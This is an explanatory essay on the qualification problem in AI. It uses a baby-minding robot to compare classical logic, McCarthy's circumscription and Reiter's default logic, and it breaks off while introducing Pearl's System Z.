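# The qualification problem: what a robot must assume before it infers that a silent baby is fine

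## The silent baby and the qualification problem

The qualification problem in artificial intelligence and philosophy is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for a commonsense rule, or an ordinary action, to work as expected. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed giving a computer common sense by writing everyday knowledge as sentences of logic. He later ran into the qualification problem because much of that knowledge turned out to consist of rules that work only when many other conditions hold. People leave these conditions out when they state the rules, usually because they never think of them.

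A household robot that minds a baby at night might follow the rule of thumb that if the baby is silent, the baby is fine, meaning in no danger and in need of no attention. The rule works on almost every night because the baby is breathing, but a baby that has stopped breathing is also silent. Breathing is a background assumption, a condition that the rule depends on but does not state. A parent explaining the rule to a babysitter would not add "provided the baby is breathing", because the babysitter would not need to hear it, but the robot has only the stated rule.

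### The rule in classical logic

Classical logic is the logic of mathematical proof, and it is where McCarthy started. In its notation the rule is

Silent → Fine

with the arrow standing for "if … then". A conditional of this kind is false in exactly one case, when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. A programmer who enters Silent → Fine has therefore ruled out every silent baby who is not fine, without exception.

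Now write ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The following is a consequence of the rule:

(Silent ∧ ¬Breathing) → Fine

Suppose the baby is silent and not breathing. Then the baby is silent, so the rule gives Fine. The derivation doesn't use the fact that the baby is not breathing. The same derivation works for a baby who is silent and feverish, or silent and no longer in the house, because in classical logic, adding a condition to the "if" part never cancels a conclusion.

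Logicians call the general property monotonicity. If a sentence q follows from a set of sentences A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains A. McCarthy gave the reason in *Circumscription*, his 1980 paper on the problem. A proof from A is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences. Every premise in A is also in B, so the same sequence is a proof from B. The same result follows from models, which are the possible situations that make a set of sentences true. A entails q if and only if q is true in every model of A. Every model of B is also a model of A, so B entails q too.

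This is right for mathematics, where nobody has to recheck Pythagoras' theorem when somebody proves a new result about circles. But a robot in a nursery may learn something new that gives it a reason to withdraw a conclusion it has just drawn.

A programmer who notices the trouble may try a patch, a further rule for babies who are not breathing:

¬Breathing → ¬Fine

The patch is true, but it makes matters worse. If the robot is given the facts Silent and ¬Breathing, the original rule yields Fine and the patch yields ¬Fine. In classical logic, any sentence follows from such a contradiction. From Fine, the robot may infer "the baby is fine or the kitchen is on fire", because an "or" sentence is true if either side is. ¬Fine rules out the left side, so the robot may conclude that the kitchen is on fire. By the same steps, it may conclude "the baby is breathing" or "there is no need to call an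 ambulance".

There is a quieter version of the same fault, and it is arguably the nastier one. Suppose that the robot has a microphone and no means of observing breath. It never learns ¬Breathing, so no contradiction appears. But the patch is equivalent to Fine → Breathing, and together with the original rule that gives

Silent → Breathing

So when the robot hears nothing, it uses the rule to prove that the baby is breathing, which is the assumption that made the rule safe.

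### Adding the missing conditions

The obvious repair is to write the assumption into the rule, and to drop the version without it:

(Silent ∧ Breathing) → Fine

This removes the contradiction. If a silent baby is not breathing, the patch applies but the repaired rule does not, so the robot correctly concludes that the baby is not fine.

The robot now cannot reach a conclusion even on an ordinary night. The microphone picks up nothing, so the robot can infer Silent, but it has no proof of Breathing. Without that, it cannot conclude that the baby is fine. It also cannot conclude that the baby is in trouble, because failing to prove Breathing does not prove ¬Breathing. The robot has to establish Breathing separately, perhaps by watching the baby's chest through a camera.

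Suppose that it does. The repaired rule is still a classical conditional, and it has the old defect one condition further on. From it follows (Silent ∧ Breathing ∧ Overheated) → Fine, and a baby can be silent, breathing and dangerously hot. So the programmer adds temperature. A baby who is breathing comfortably but has got out of the cot may need attention at once, so the programmer adds the cot. Then there is the microphone. If it is dead, the robot had no right to Silent in the first place. That condition belongs to a different rule, one the robot was using although nobody had written it down: no signal from the microphone means no sound from the baby. With these additions the robot's knowledge looks like this:

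(NoSignal ∧ MicrophoneWorks) → Silent

(Silent ∧ Breathing ∧ InCot ∧ ¬Overheated) → Fine

To infer Breathing from a camera picture, the robot needs a rule such as "if the chest rises and falls, the baby is breathing". This rule has unwritten conditions of its own, such as that the picture is live and that the movement is not a blanket stirring in the draught from a fan. The robot must prove each of these from further rules, which add another level of conditions to the list.

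A short rule for inferring that a silent baby is fine is unsafe because it covers cases in which the baby is not fine. Adding conditions makes the rule safer but harder to apply. Nobody can list every condition, and long before the list was complete, the robot would have to prove more than it can. A robot that insisted on checking the whole list would spend the night doing so, or would wake the parents each time the baby fell asleep.

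People manage without any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a plan for getting to the airport, which an earthquake, a meteor strike or a highway accident could wreck. A sensible traveller ignores the earthquake and the meteor, and often the accident as well. The entry lists several reasons for ignoring a contingency, including its low probability, a feeling for what is normal, freedom from blame for overlooking it, the effort of further thought, and laziness. The entry also expresses doubt that anyone has disentangled these reasons. In the baby's case, the main reason is probably the feeling for what is normal. On most nights, a parent who hears silence does not wonder whether the baby has stopped breathing, let alone estimate the chance of it.

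### McCarthy's rowboat

McCarthy encountered the problem while working on how a program could decide what to do. His 1959 proposal was for a program that would represent its knowledge mainly as sentences in a logical language, deduce from them that it should perform a certain act, perform it, and then decide again in the resulting situation. Such a program needs sentences about its particular circumstances and sentences of general common sense. The general ones caused trouble immediately, McCarthy (1979) recalled in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, because stating the conditions for an action to succeed seemed to require "an infinite amount of detail".

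McCarthy's example was crossing a river by boat. If the boat is a rowboat, the oars and the rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars to the side) must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. The baby rule fails in the same two ways. When McCarthy published the passage in 1980, he kept the rowboat but replaced the claim of infinity with "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". The milder wording is easier to defend and does not weaken the argument, because a list too long to write, or to check before morning, is enough to stop the robot even if someone could complete it in principle.

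The name is older than the 1980 paper. In a 1977 lecture, McCarthy presented "what we call the qualification problem" as an argument with a critic. He began with the simplest statement about boats that he could write: if a boat is at one point on the shore, some things get into it, someone propels it to another point, and the things get out, then they will be at the other point. This is too rigid to be true, since the boat may have a leak or no oars. Each time someone amends the statement, the critic demands another amendment. McCarthy's joking example was a diesel boat whose upright exhaust stack must not take a direct hit from a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk. The example is hard to dismiss because this could in fact stop the boat, and nobody would have written it down beforehand.

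Secondary accounts sometimes date the qualification problem later than McCarthy did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1986 McCarthy paper, which considers the rule that turning the ignition key starts a car. According to his own texts, the name dates from 1977 or earlier and the problem itself from around 1959.

The 1977 lecture also distinguishes two kinds of inadequacy, which helps explain what is wrong with the robot. McCarthy imagined a machine that stores its observations as sentences in a database, adds other sentences only when they follow logically from those already there, and acts whenever it derives a sentence of the form "I should emit output X now". He called a theory epistemologically inadequate if no program could reach the goal from it, however fast it ran, and heuristically inadequate if the theory would suffice but no program could use it at a reasonable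 speed. If a robot has only a microphone and the rule (Silent ∧ Breathing) → Fine, its theory is epistemologically inadequate. Nothing in the database implies Breathing, so a faster processor would not help it infer Fine. If the same robot also had a camera, a thermometer and a few hundred conditions to verify, speed would become a problem too.

The critic reappears in the 1980 paper, this time solving a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can easily search for the answer once somebody has reduced each situation to three numbers, the counts of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It then looks for a path from 331 to 000. McCarthy asked what justifies that reduction. He imagined an "inventive dunce" who proposes walking to a bridge upstream,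 then using a helicopter, then a winged horse, arguing that nobody said there weren't any. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

None of this contradicts the text of the puzzle. The three numbers cannot represent a leak, much as Silent → Fine cannot represent whether the baby is breathing. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence to the puzzle saying that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve it without one. He also noted that, by convention, a puzzle contains only what its text mentions or implies, whereas someone on a real river bank would treat the absence of anything else as a hypothesis. A robot in a nursery has to do the same.

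### From actions to states

In the rowboat rule, the action of rowing causes the crossing, whereas a robot that applies Silent → Fine only infers one state of the baby from another. Silence is evidence about the baby's condition rather than a cause of it, and it can have several causes, including sleep, stopped breathing, an empty cot and a dead microphone.

The same logical problem arises for rules about actions and rules about states, because both are general conditionals whose "if" part omits most of what the conclusion depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the problem in "just about any commonsense generalization". Philosophers know it from discussions of ceteris paribus generalizations, which hold only "other things being equal". The problem may be worse for inferences about states, because mistakes can be harder to notice. A rower notices when an oar snaps, but if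 a robot wrongly concludes that a silent baby is fine, the continued silence doesn't reveal the mistake.

Writers sometimes confuse the qualification problem with two related problems. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Pat Hayes named in 1969, is the problem of expressing what an event leaves unchanged. After the robot draws the curtains, it needs some reason to conclude that the baby is still in the cot. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. If the robot wheels the cot into the next room, the baby and the blanket move too, though no one listed their movement among the effects of pushing a cot. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, gives a similar example in which a robot carries a box containing a cup with an egg in it. The qualification problem concerns whether the push works at all. The wheels must turn, the door must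 be wide enough, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end.

McCarthy suspected in 1977 that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, and said that nobody had fully carried out the reduction. The two problems differ in how much it helps to write out every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can solve the purely logical frame problem within classical logic by writing explicit axioms for what each action leaves unchanged. In a small world, that is tedious but finite. It is hard to see a similar method that would solve the qualification problem, because the missing conditions involve things that the programmer never put into the small world.

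### Living with the short rule

One response is to keep the short rule and accept its exceptions. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, defended something close to this. He observed that paint and a brush are enough to paint a wall in a simple world, but in a realistic one the paint may have dried out, the brush may be the wrong size, or another person may get in the way. Researchers who write rules about actions know this, and mostly carry on after briefly acknowledging the qualification problem. Schubert recommended reasoning classically from rules that are practically certain and revising them when they fail. For example, he would change his rule about paint if a wall he painted blue dried green.

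This approach keeps the reasoning simple, and Schubert used it to work through a dozen or so test problems, most of which he solved without leaving classical logic, although their designer had meant them as a challenge for logics that give up monotonicity. But he conceded that ordinary first-order logic (classical logic with "all" and "some") cannot express that an event is very unlikely and may happen anyway. He used probabilities for the one test problem that depended on such an event, a potato in a car's tailpipe. Revising a conclusion after meeting an exception is acceptable for wall paint, but not for the baby, because the exception is the very event the parents wanted somebody to listen for.

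Another response is to put the exceptions into an "unless" clause. McCarthy suggested that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. Similarly, a silent baby is fine unless something is wrong. This rule is short and true, but nearly empty. McCarthy admitted that the corresponding rule for tools is nearly empty too, because taken literally it means that a tool can be used for its purpose unless it can't. He still thought the rule worth having because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool.

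In classical logic, however, the clause achieves very little. The robot must prove that nothing is wrong before it can conclude Fine, so it still has to check the whole list: the breathing, the heat, the cot, the microphone and anything else the critic thinks of. It needs to be able to assume that nothing is wrong as long as it has no sign of trouble, and to withdraw its conclusion if a sensor reports that the breathing has stopped. Classical logic is monotonic, so a conclusion can't be withdrawn when new information arrives. McCarthy concluded that adding sentences or ordinary inference rules could not give a logic this ability. His circumscription and Raymond Reiter's default logic, both published in 1980, provide it by giving up monotonicity.

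## Rules that hold unless something is abnormal

Circumscription keeps the "unless" clause and lets the robot assume that nothing is wrong beyond what the facts require. McCarthy's symbol for "something is wrong here" is Ab, short for "abnormal". The baby rule becomes

Silent ∧ ¬Ab → Fine

and a separate sentence names one thing that counts as abnormal:

¬Breathing → Ab

Circumscription lets the robot conjecture ¬Ab without proving it, as long as the facts permit. Default logic leaves the classical sentences unchanged and adds a new kind of inference rule. On an ordinary night, both methods can let the robot infer Fine, but they can differ over whether it also concludes that the baby is breathing.

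### Keeping abnormality to a minimum

McCarthy introduced circumscription in 1980 with an example about toy blocks. Suppose a program is told that A, B and C are blocks. Classical logic leaves open whether there are others. Circumscribing "block" means assuming that the word applies to as few things as possible, so the program concludes that A, B and C are the only blocks. If the program is then told that D is also a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

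The same can be done with Ab. If the robot knows Silent and the two sentences above, five situations are possible:

| Breathing | Ab | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |

The fourth row, a baby who is fine without breathing, is absurd. It is on the list because neither sentence connects breathing with being fine; ¬Breathing → Ab connects breathing only with abnormality.

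Ab is false only in the top row. If Breathing and Fine may both vary, the robot can compare any row with any other, and it keeps only the top row. In that row the baby is fine and breathing, so the robot concludes both.

Now the robot learns that the baby is not breathing. Only the bottom two rows are consistent with this. Ab is true in both, so minimising it rules out neither. The baby is fine in one row but not in the other, so the robot withdraws Fine without concluding that the baby is not fine.

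McCarthy expressed the minimisation as a formula, so that a program could reason with it without drawing up tables. Let T(Ab, Fine, Breathing) stand for everything the robot has been told, here Silent and the two sentences. The circumscription is

T(Ab, Fine, Breathing) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀Fine′ ∀Breathing′ [ T(Ab′, Fine′, Breathing′) ∧ (Ab′ → Ab) → (Ab ↔ Ab′) ]

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ↔ means "if and only if", and the primed letters stand for alternative values. The formula means that T is true and that no other way of making T true has less abnormality. To use it, the robot picks convenient alternative values, a step for which McCarthy recommended "wishful thinking". It tries Ab′ false, Fine′ true and Breathing′ true. These values satisfy T, and "false → Ab" holds whatever Ab is, so the formula gives Ab ↔ false, which is ¬Ab. By classical logic, Silent and ¬Ab then give Fine, and ¬Ab and "¬Breathing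 → Ab" give Breathing.

If T also contains the fact ¬Breathing, the wishful choice fails because Breathing′ has to be false. That makes Ab′ true, so the robot can no longer derive ¬Ab.

So the robot again infers from silence that the baby is breathing, as it did in classical logic with the patched rule. This time the inference is only a conjecture, so the robot withdraws it if it receives a report that the breathing has stopped. In classical logic, the same report produced a contradiction.

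### What may vary

Suppose that the designer holds Breathing fixed instead. The robot may now compare two rows only if they agree about breathing. The top row still beats the other two rows with a breathing baby, but it no longer counts against the rows in which the baby is not breathing. Three rows survive, and in one of them the baby is not fine, so Fine doesn't follow from silence. What does follow is that something is abnormal exactly when the baby is not breathing, and from this the robot gets

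(Silent ∧ Breathing) → Fine

This is the long rule from the previous section, and the robot still cannot apply it because it has no proof of Breathing.

In the 1980 version of circumscription, every predicate (a symbol such as Ab or Fine that is true or false of things) stayed fixed except the one being minimised. This makes the baby's case worse still, because with Fine fixed too, no row with less abnormality rules out the row where the baby is breathing, abnormal and not fine. The robot could learn that the baby is breathing and still not be able to conclude that it is fine. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of a paper published the next year, let other predicates vary along with the minimised one. He compared this to a minimisation problem in calculus, where some quantities are variables chosen to reach the minimum and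 others are parameters that stay fixed.

His main example was a set of rules about which birds can fly. He let "flies" vary, because the purpose of the rules was to work out what flies. He preferred to hold "bird" fixed, on the intuition that people settle whether something is a bird before they ask whether it flies. By the same intuition, the designer would hold Breathing fixed, since people surely settle whether a baby is breathing before they ask whether it is fine. But somebody tells the program in the bird example that Tweety is a canary, whereas the robot has no such report that the baby is breathing.

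Letting too much vary also has odd results. In McCarthy's rules every bird is abnormal in some respect, if only because most things can't fly. If "bird" and the names of the species may all vary, minimisation removes the abnormality by removing the birds, and the program concludes that there are none. McCarthy also listed, among the unwanted conclusions of circumscription, that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned one. In the same way, minimisation leads the robot to conclude that the baby is breathing, because a baby who isn't breathing would add an abnormality.

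McCarthy suggested that letting only the ostriches in the present situation vary might fix some of this. A program could then accept that ostriches exist and still assume there are none here. Likewise, the robot could know that babies sometimes stop breathing and still conclude that this one has not.

Whether the robot may assume that nothing is abnormal depends on the basis for the assumption. One basis McCarthy described is a convention of communication. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. A customer with a penguin would be expected to say so. A babysitter can rely on a similar convention, because parents who knew of something unusual at bedtime would have mentioned it. The convention doesn't cover changes at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to report them. For those,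 the robot has to rely on a weaker basis that McCarthy also described, conjecture from the standard case.

The choice of what may vary therefore determines what the robot takes for granted, but that choice isn't part of the baby rule. McCarthy proposed a separate "policy" database containing a statement of what to minimise and what may vary, an idea he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory". He had hoped to avoid the choice by letting every predicate vary and relying on the axioms to constrain them. Shortly before his deadline, he found a case about a canary that also seemed to need priorities between abnormalities.

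### Reiter's default logic

Default logic treats a rule of thumb as permission to draw a conclusion. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, gives the example of a man who usually goes to work by bus. Each morning he decides to take the bus unless he knows of a reason not to, and he changes his mind if he finds a strike notice at the stop.

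A default has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

The robot may draw the conclusion if it believes the prerequisite and doesn't believe the negation of the justification. It therefore needs support for the prerequisite but not for the justification. If a default has several justifications, the robot must test each one separately.

The shortest default for the baby, which can be called the plain default, is

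Silent : Fine / Fine

Given only Silent, the robot has no reason to believe ¬Fine, so it concludes Fine. It forms no belief about breathing either way. Given Silent and ¬Breathing, it still concludes Fine. Only ¬Fine would block this conclusion, and the robot can't derive ¬Fine because nobody has given it an axiom that a baby who isn't breathing is not fine. Human readers supply that connection without noticing, so the mistake is easy to miss when writing the rule.

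A guarded default repairs this by mentioning breathing in the justification:

Silent : Fine ∧ Breathing / Fine

If the robot's only information is that the baby is silent, nothing contradicts "fine and breathing", so it concludes Fine. If its information also includes ¬Breathing, it can derive that "fine and breathing" is false. The default then no longer applies, and the robot concludes neither Fine nor ¬Fine.

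Breathing must come after the colon. If it were in the prerequisite, as in Silent ∧ Breathing : Fine / Fine, the robot would first have to establish that the baby was breathing, which means watching the baby's chest again. Antoniou makes the same point with a high school dropout named Bill. Dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but we shouldn't infer that Bill has a job. The remedy is to add "not a dropout" to the justification of the employment rule. If the condition were in the prerequisite, we would have to prove that each adult had finished school before assuming he was employed.

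The justification must also keep Fine. If the default is shortened to Silent : Breathing / Fine, it still applies when a parent has told the robot that the baby is not fine, because nothing rules out breathing. It then adds Fine to a set of beliefs that already contains ¬Fine, so the robot has no acceptable set of beliefs under default logic.

Reiter calls an acceptable set of beliefs an extension, and Antoniou describes a way to construct one. The robot starts with the facts and applies defaults one at a time, keeping two sets of sentences. In contains the facts, the conclusions drawn so far and everything that follows from them. Out contains the negations of the applied defaults' justifications, which must never turn out to be true. When no further default applies, In is an extension if the two sets have no sentence in common. Otherwise, the robot discards that sequence of steps.

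Suppose the robot has a breathing monitor and a second default, Alert : ¬Breathing / ¬Breathing, meaning that an alert normally indicates that the baby has stopped breathing. The baby is silent and an alert arrives. If the robot applies the guarded default first, it adds Fine to In and "not both fine and breathing" to Out. The alert default then adds ¬Breathing to In, which implies "not both fine and breathing." In and Out now overlap, so this sequence fails. If the robot applies the alert default first, it adds ¬Breathing to In, and the guarded default no longer applies. This sequence gives the only extension, which doesn't contain Fine. With the plain default, the robot would believe that the baby was fine and not breathing.

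A set of facts and defaults can have several extensions, or none, as with the parent's report above. Reiter proved that at least one exists if every default is normal, meaning that its justification is the same as its conclusion. The plain default is normal but the guarded one is not, so a designer who chooses the safer, guarded rule loses this general guarantee. Antoniou describes two attitudes to missing extensions. One is that nonsensical rules should produce no answer, just as nobody blames a programming language for a faulty program. The other is that a logic should tolerate some bad information, particularly when it comes from many places. The second is more attractive for a nursery robot, because one badly written default could otherwise prevent it from drawing any conclusion, including that it should call for help.

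### Assuming without believing

With the guarded default, the robot relies on the assumption that the baby is breathing but does not add it to its beliefs. Under circumscription with Breathing free to vary, the robot believes that the baby is breathing and may use this as a premise elsewhere. For example, if it has to write a log for the parents, it could enter "breathing normally" at two o'clock because the microphone was quiet, which the guarded default would not lead it to do.

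McCarthy had a good example of why the difference is useful. If a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them. Someone hurrying to catch a train from the far platform should take the bridge, because a train might be coming. But they should not conclude that the train is there, since they would then think they were too late and give up. In default logic, the possibility of a train can appear in the justification and "unsafe to cross" in the conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription doesn't deal with possibility directly and might not handle the case entirely satisfactorily. A nursery version would be

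Silent : ¬Breathing / CheckBaby

with which the robot goes to look because the baby might not be breathing, and doesn't call an ambulance.

The drawback is that the assumptions behind different defaults can be inconsistent with each other. Antoniou gives an example from David Poole, in which a robot treats each of its two arms as usable unless that arm is broken. The robot knows that one arm is broken, but not which. It has no proof that the left arm is broken, so it concludes that the left arm is usable, and it concludes the same about the right arm. Similarly, a robot that knows one of its two microphones is dead, but not which, could end up trusting both. Circumscription avoids this particular mistake because it assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow. Here the minimum is one dead microphone, so the robot concludes that one microphone works without concluding which.

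Some logicians have changed default logic to require that all the assumptions be jointly consistent, but this also rules out some sensible reasoning. In Antoniou's counterexample, a traveller packs a sweater because the weather may be bad and a swimsuit because it may be good. Packing both is sensible even though the two assumptions contradict each other. The nursery robot needs both kinds of reasoning. Checking on a baby who is probably fine is like packing the sweater, but the robot's assumptions need to be jointly consistent when it trusts two microphones, as in the example of trusting two arms.

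Circumscription is also better at reaching general conclusions. McCarthy pointed out that a default may show that each individual block isn't on block A without showing that no blocks are on A. In a house with twins, the default lets the robot conclude separately that each silent twin is fine. By circumscribing Ab, the robot can conclude that every silent baby in the house is fine, including any baby it has no name for. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much the robot should assume.

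### Weak and strong exceptions

With ¬Breathing → Ab, or with the guarded default, the robot stops concluding that the baby is fine, but it doesn't conclude that anything is wrong. McCarthy's bird rules contain many sentences of this kind, which he called cancellation of inheritance axioms. One of them makes ostriches abnormal with respect to flying. He noted that it only stops us from using the rule about birds to infer that an ostrich flies. It doesn't imply that an ostrich can't fly, so he needed another rule to conclude that ostriches normally stay on the ground.

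Lecture slides by Yulia Kahl of the College of Charleston illustrate the two kinds of exception with the default that students are normally afraid of mathematics. Mathematics students are not afraid of it, which makes them a strong exception. Computer science students may or may not be afraid of it, so they are a weak exception, and the default supports no conclusion about them.

In the nursery, a sedative is a reasonable weak exception. A baby who has had one will be quiet whether or not anything is wrong, so silence is no longer good evidence, but most sedated babies are fine. Sedated → Ab is all the robot needs. Stopped breathing calls for a strong exception:

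¬Breathing → ¬Fine

In classical logic, the sentence ¬Breathing → ¬Fine contradicts the original rule, Silent → Fine, when a silent baby stops breathing. Circumscription avoids this contradiction because its rule, Silent ∧ ¬Ab → Fine, implies only that something is abnormal if a silent baby is not fine. When a silent baby stops breathing, the robot therefore concludes both ¬Fine and Ab, without needing the separate sentence ¬Breathing → Ab. In default logic, ¬Fine blocks both the plain and the guarded default.

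The difference matters because the robot has to act on its conclusions. Suppose it acts only when it deduces that it should, like the program McCarthy proposed in 1959, and has the rule "if the baby is not fine, wake the parents". With only a weak exception for breathing, a robot that learns the baby has stopped breathing withdraws Fine but does not conclude that the baby is not fine, so it does not wake the parents. A designer could tell the robot to wake the parents whenever it fails to conclude Fine, but it would then wake them for every sedated baby.

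The strong exception has a side effect on an ordinary night. It is equivalent to Fine → Breathing, so any method that leads the robot to Fine now leads it to Breathing too. The table gives the robot's conclusions, with Fine free to vary in both versions of circumscription:

| Method | Silent | Silent, not breathing | Silent, after adding ¬Breathing → ¬Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscription, Breathing may vary | Fine, Breathing | neither Fine nor ¬Fine | Fine, Breathing |
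| Circumscription, Breathing fixed | neither Fine nor ¬Fine | neither Fine nor ¬Fine | neither Fine nor ¬Fine |
| Plain default | Fine | Fine | Fine, Breathing |
| Guarded default | Fine | neither Fine nor ¬Fine | Fine, Breathing |

Once the strong exception is in place, all four methods give ¬Fine for a silent baby who is known not to be breathing.

The side effect can be dangerous if the robot gets its information about breathing through another default. In the example of the silent baby and the alert, now with the strong exception, a robot that applies the guarded default first concludes Fine and then Breathing. Its belief in Breathing stops the alert default from applying. In and Out have no members in common, so this is an extension, and in it the robot disregards the monitor. In a second extension, the robot heeds the alert and concludes that the baby is not fine. Default logic does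 not rank one extension above the other, so the designer needs some way to give the alert priority.

Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, define an exception as "an individual justifiably excluded from a generalisation, without causing a contradiction". They distinguish this from an error, in which the information about the individual is faulty, and from a counterexample, which shows that the generalisation is false. A silent baby who has stopped breathing is an exception to the baby rule. If the baby is crying but the microphone is dead, the robot's belief in Silent is an error. The rule that needs changing is the one the robot uses to infer a quiet baby from a quiet microphone, because adding an exception to the baby rule would not correct that belief.

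### Adding an exception without rewriting the rule

When the parents point out that a silent baby may be too hot, the designer who uses circumscription adds one sentence,

Overheated → Ab

and leaves Silent ∧ ¬Ab → Fine as it was. A baby out of the cot takes another sentence. In McCarthy's bird rules, each new kind of flightless bird costs two axioms, one to cancel the rule that birds fly and one to say that this kind normally doesn't. He saw it as an advantage over probability that nobody has to fix the space of all possibilities in advance. When new cases turn up, the existing axioms stay.

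The guarded default lacks this convenience. To cover overheating, the designer has to open it up and write Silent : Fine ∧ Breathing ∧ ¬Overheated / Fine, and do the same again for the cot. The lecture slides *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP*, on answer set programming (a programming method closely related to default logic), warn that rules built up in this way become cumbersome, hard to read and prone to error. The remedy given there is to borrow the abnormality predicate. For the baby this gives

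Silent : Fine ∧ ¬Ab / Fine

with ¬Breathing → Ab and Overheated → Ab as separate sentences. If the robot knows only that the baby is silent, it concludes Fine, and it still forms no belief about breathing or temperature. If it learns that the baby is too hot, it derives Ab and the default no longer applies.

A robot with several rules needs more than one Ab. Suppose it also assumes that a crying baby is hungry unless something is abnormal. A teething baby is an exception to this rule, but that shouldn't stop the robot from drawing conclusions when the same baby falls quiet. McCarthy observed that every object is abnormal in some way, so he attached abnormality to particular aspects of a thing. The robot would have one predicate for abnormal silence and another for abnormal crying. He conceded that these aspects were unintuitive and "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

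With circumscription, each new exception leaves the baby rule unchanged but lengthens the policy statement, which specifies what may vary. After adding Overheated → Ab, the designer must decide whether Overheated may vary. If it stays fixed, situations with an overheated baby remain after the minimisation, and the robot can no longer conclude Fine from silence, even when nothing suggests that the baby is hot. McCarthy noted that new kinds of bird were awkward to add for a similar reason, since each had to be added to the list of things that may vary.

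Reasoning with such rules also requires extra computation. McCarthy checked a small version of the bird example with an interactive theorem prover called EKL. The proof that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches took 21 steps, and because EKL could not perform circumscription, he had to enter its result as an assumption. In 1985 he knew of no reasoning program that used circumscription. He thought default logic was difficult too, because a program has to establish that its assumptions are consistent with everything else it believes, perhaps by constructing a model.

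The two logics seem useful enough to justify these drawbacks. Sacco and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a rule has either an incomplete list of exceptions or a nearly empty "unless" clause. Philosophers of science know this dilemma from laws that hold only when nothing interferes. Circumscription and default logic make the "unless" clause useful because they let the robot assume that nothing interferes and draw a conclusion from silence.

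The list of exceptions is still incomplete. The long classical rule kept the robot from concluding Fine whenever it could not prove a condition, whereas the rule with Ab lets it conclude Fine even when an exception that nobody has written down applies. Suppose that a blanket has slipped over the baby's face, the camera has detected this, and the robot has the fact BlanketOverFace in its database. If nothing in the database links blankets to Ab, directly or indirectly, the robot finds no abnormality and concludes from the silence that the baby is fine.

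## Conflicting rules and irrelevant facts

A robot can go wrong even when its designer has written a rule for the dangerous case, because that rule may conflict with the rule about silence. Take "a baby that is not breathing is not fine". As a law without exceptions this is slightly too strong, since healthy babies sometimes pause for a few seconds between breaths, so a careful designer might make it a default as well. With S for silent, F for fine and N for not breathing, the robot then has two defaults:

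S : F / F

N : ¬F / ¬F

Suppose the robot knows both S and N. If it applies the silence default first, it concludes F, which blocks the breathing default. If it applies the breathing default first, it concludes ¬F, which blocks the silence default. In default logic, both results are extensions.

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP* describes two ways to handle multiple extensions. A credulous reasoner picks one arbitrarily, and a sceptical one believes only what all the extensions have in common. A credulous robot might therefore conclude that a baby who has stopped breathing is fine. A sceptical robot concludes neither F nor ¬F, so if its instructions are to wake the parents when the baby is not fine, it does not wake them.

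### Preferring the more specific rule

A baby who is not breathing makes no sound, so babies who are not breathing are a subclass of silent babies, as penguins are a subclass of birds. When defaults about a class and a subclass conflict, most people use the one about the subclass. If the rule that birds fly could override the rule that penguins don't, the penguin rule would be useless, because every penguin is a bird. For the same reason, the robot learns nothing new from the silence once it knows that the baby is not breathing.

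Logicians call this preference specificity. Default logic doesn't apply it automatically. The example in the slides includes the rule that penguins are birds and still produces two answers. The designer can add priorities so that the robot always applies the breathing default before the silence default, which leaves only the extension with ¬F. But someone has to assign the priorities and revise them as the number of rules grows. The slides add another abnormality predicate to handle very fit penguins, which may fly.

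Circumscription also needs priorities, but Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) observed in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that it has no standard procedure for choosing them. They attributed part of the problem to the way circumscription expresses rules. It translates both "if the baby is not breathing, it is normally fine" and "normally, if the baby is not breathing, it is fine" as N ∧ ¬Ab → F or something logically equivalent, where N means the baby is not breathing, Ab means the situation is abnormal, and F means the baby is fine. The first sentence is false and dangerous, but the second is true because the baby is breathing on a normal night, and a classical conditional with a false "if" part is true.

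Kraus and her co-authors therefore treated "if …, normally …" as a basic relation between two statements. It is written here with a double arrow, so S ⇒ F means that if the baby is silent, it is normally fine. The robot now has three rules:

S ⇒ F

N ⇒ S

N ⇒ ¬F

### Working out the priorities

Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) derives the priorities from the rules themselves. *Goldszmidt & Pearl (1996)*, a formal treatment of the penguin example, contrasts this with Veltman's approach of stipulating by hand that flying is abnormal for penguins.

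The method tests whether rules can hold together. A situation breaks a rule if the rule's "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. A set of rules tolerates a rule if some situation makes both parts of that rule true and breaks no rule in the set.

The set tolerates S ⇒ F. A baby who is silent, fine and breathing makes both parts of this rule true without breaking the two rules about N, which don't apply to this baby.

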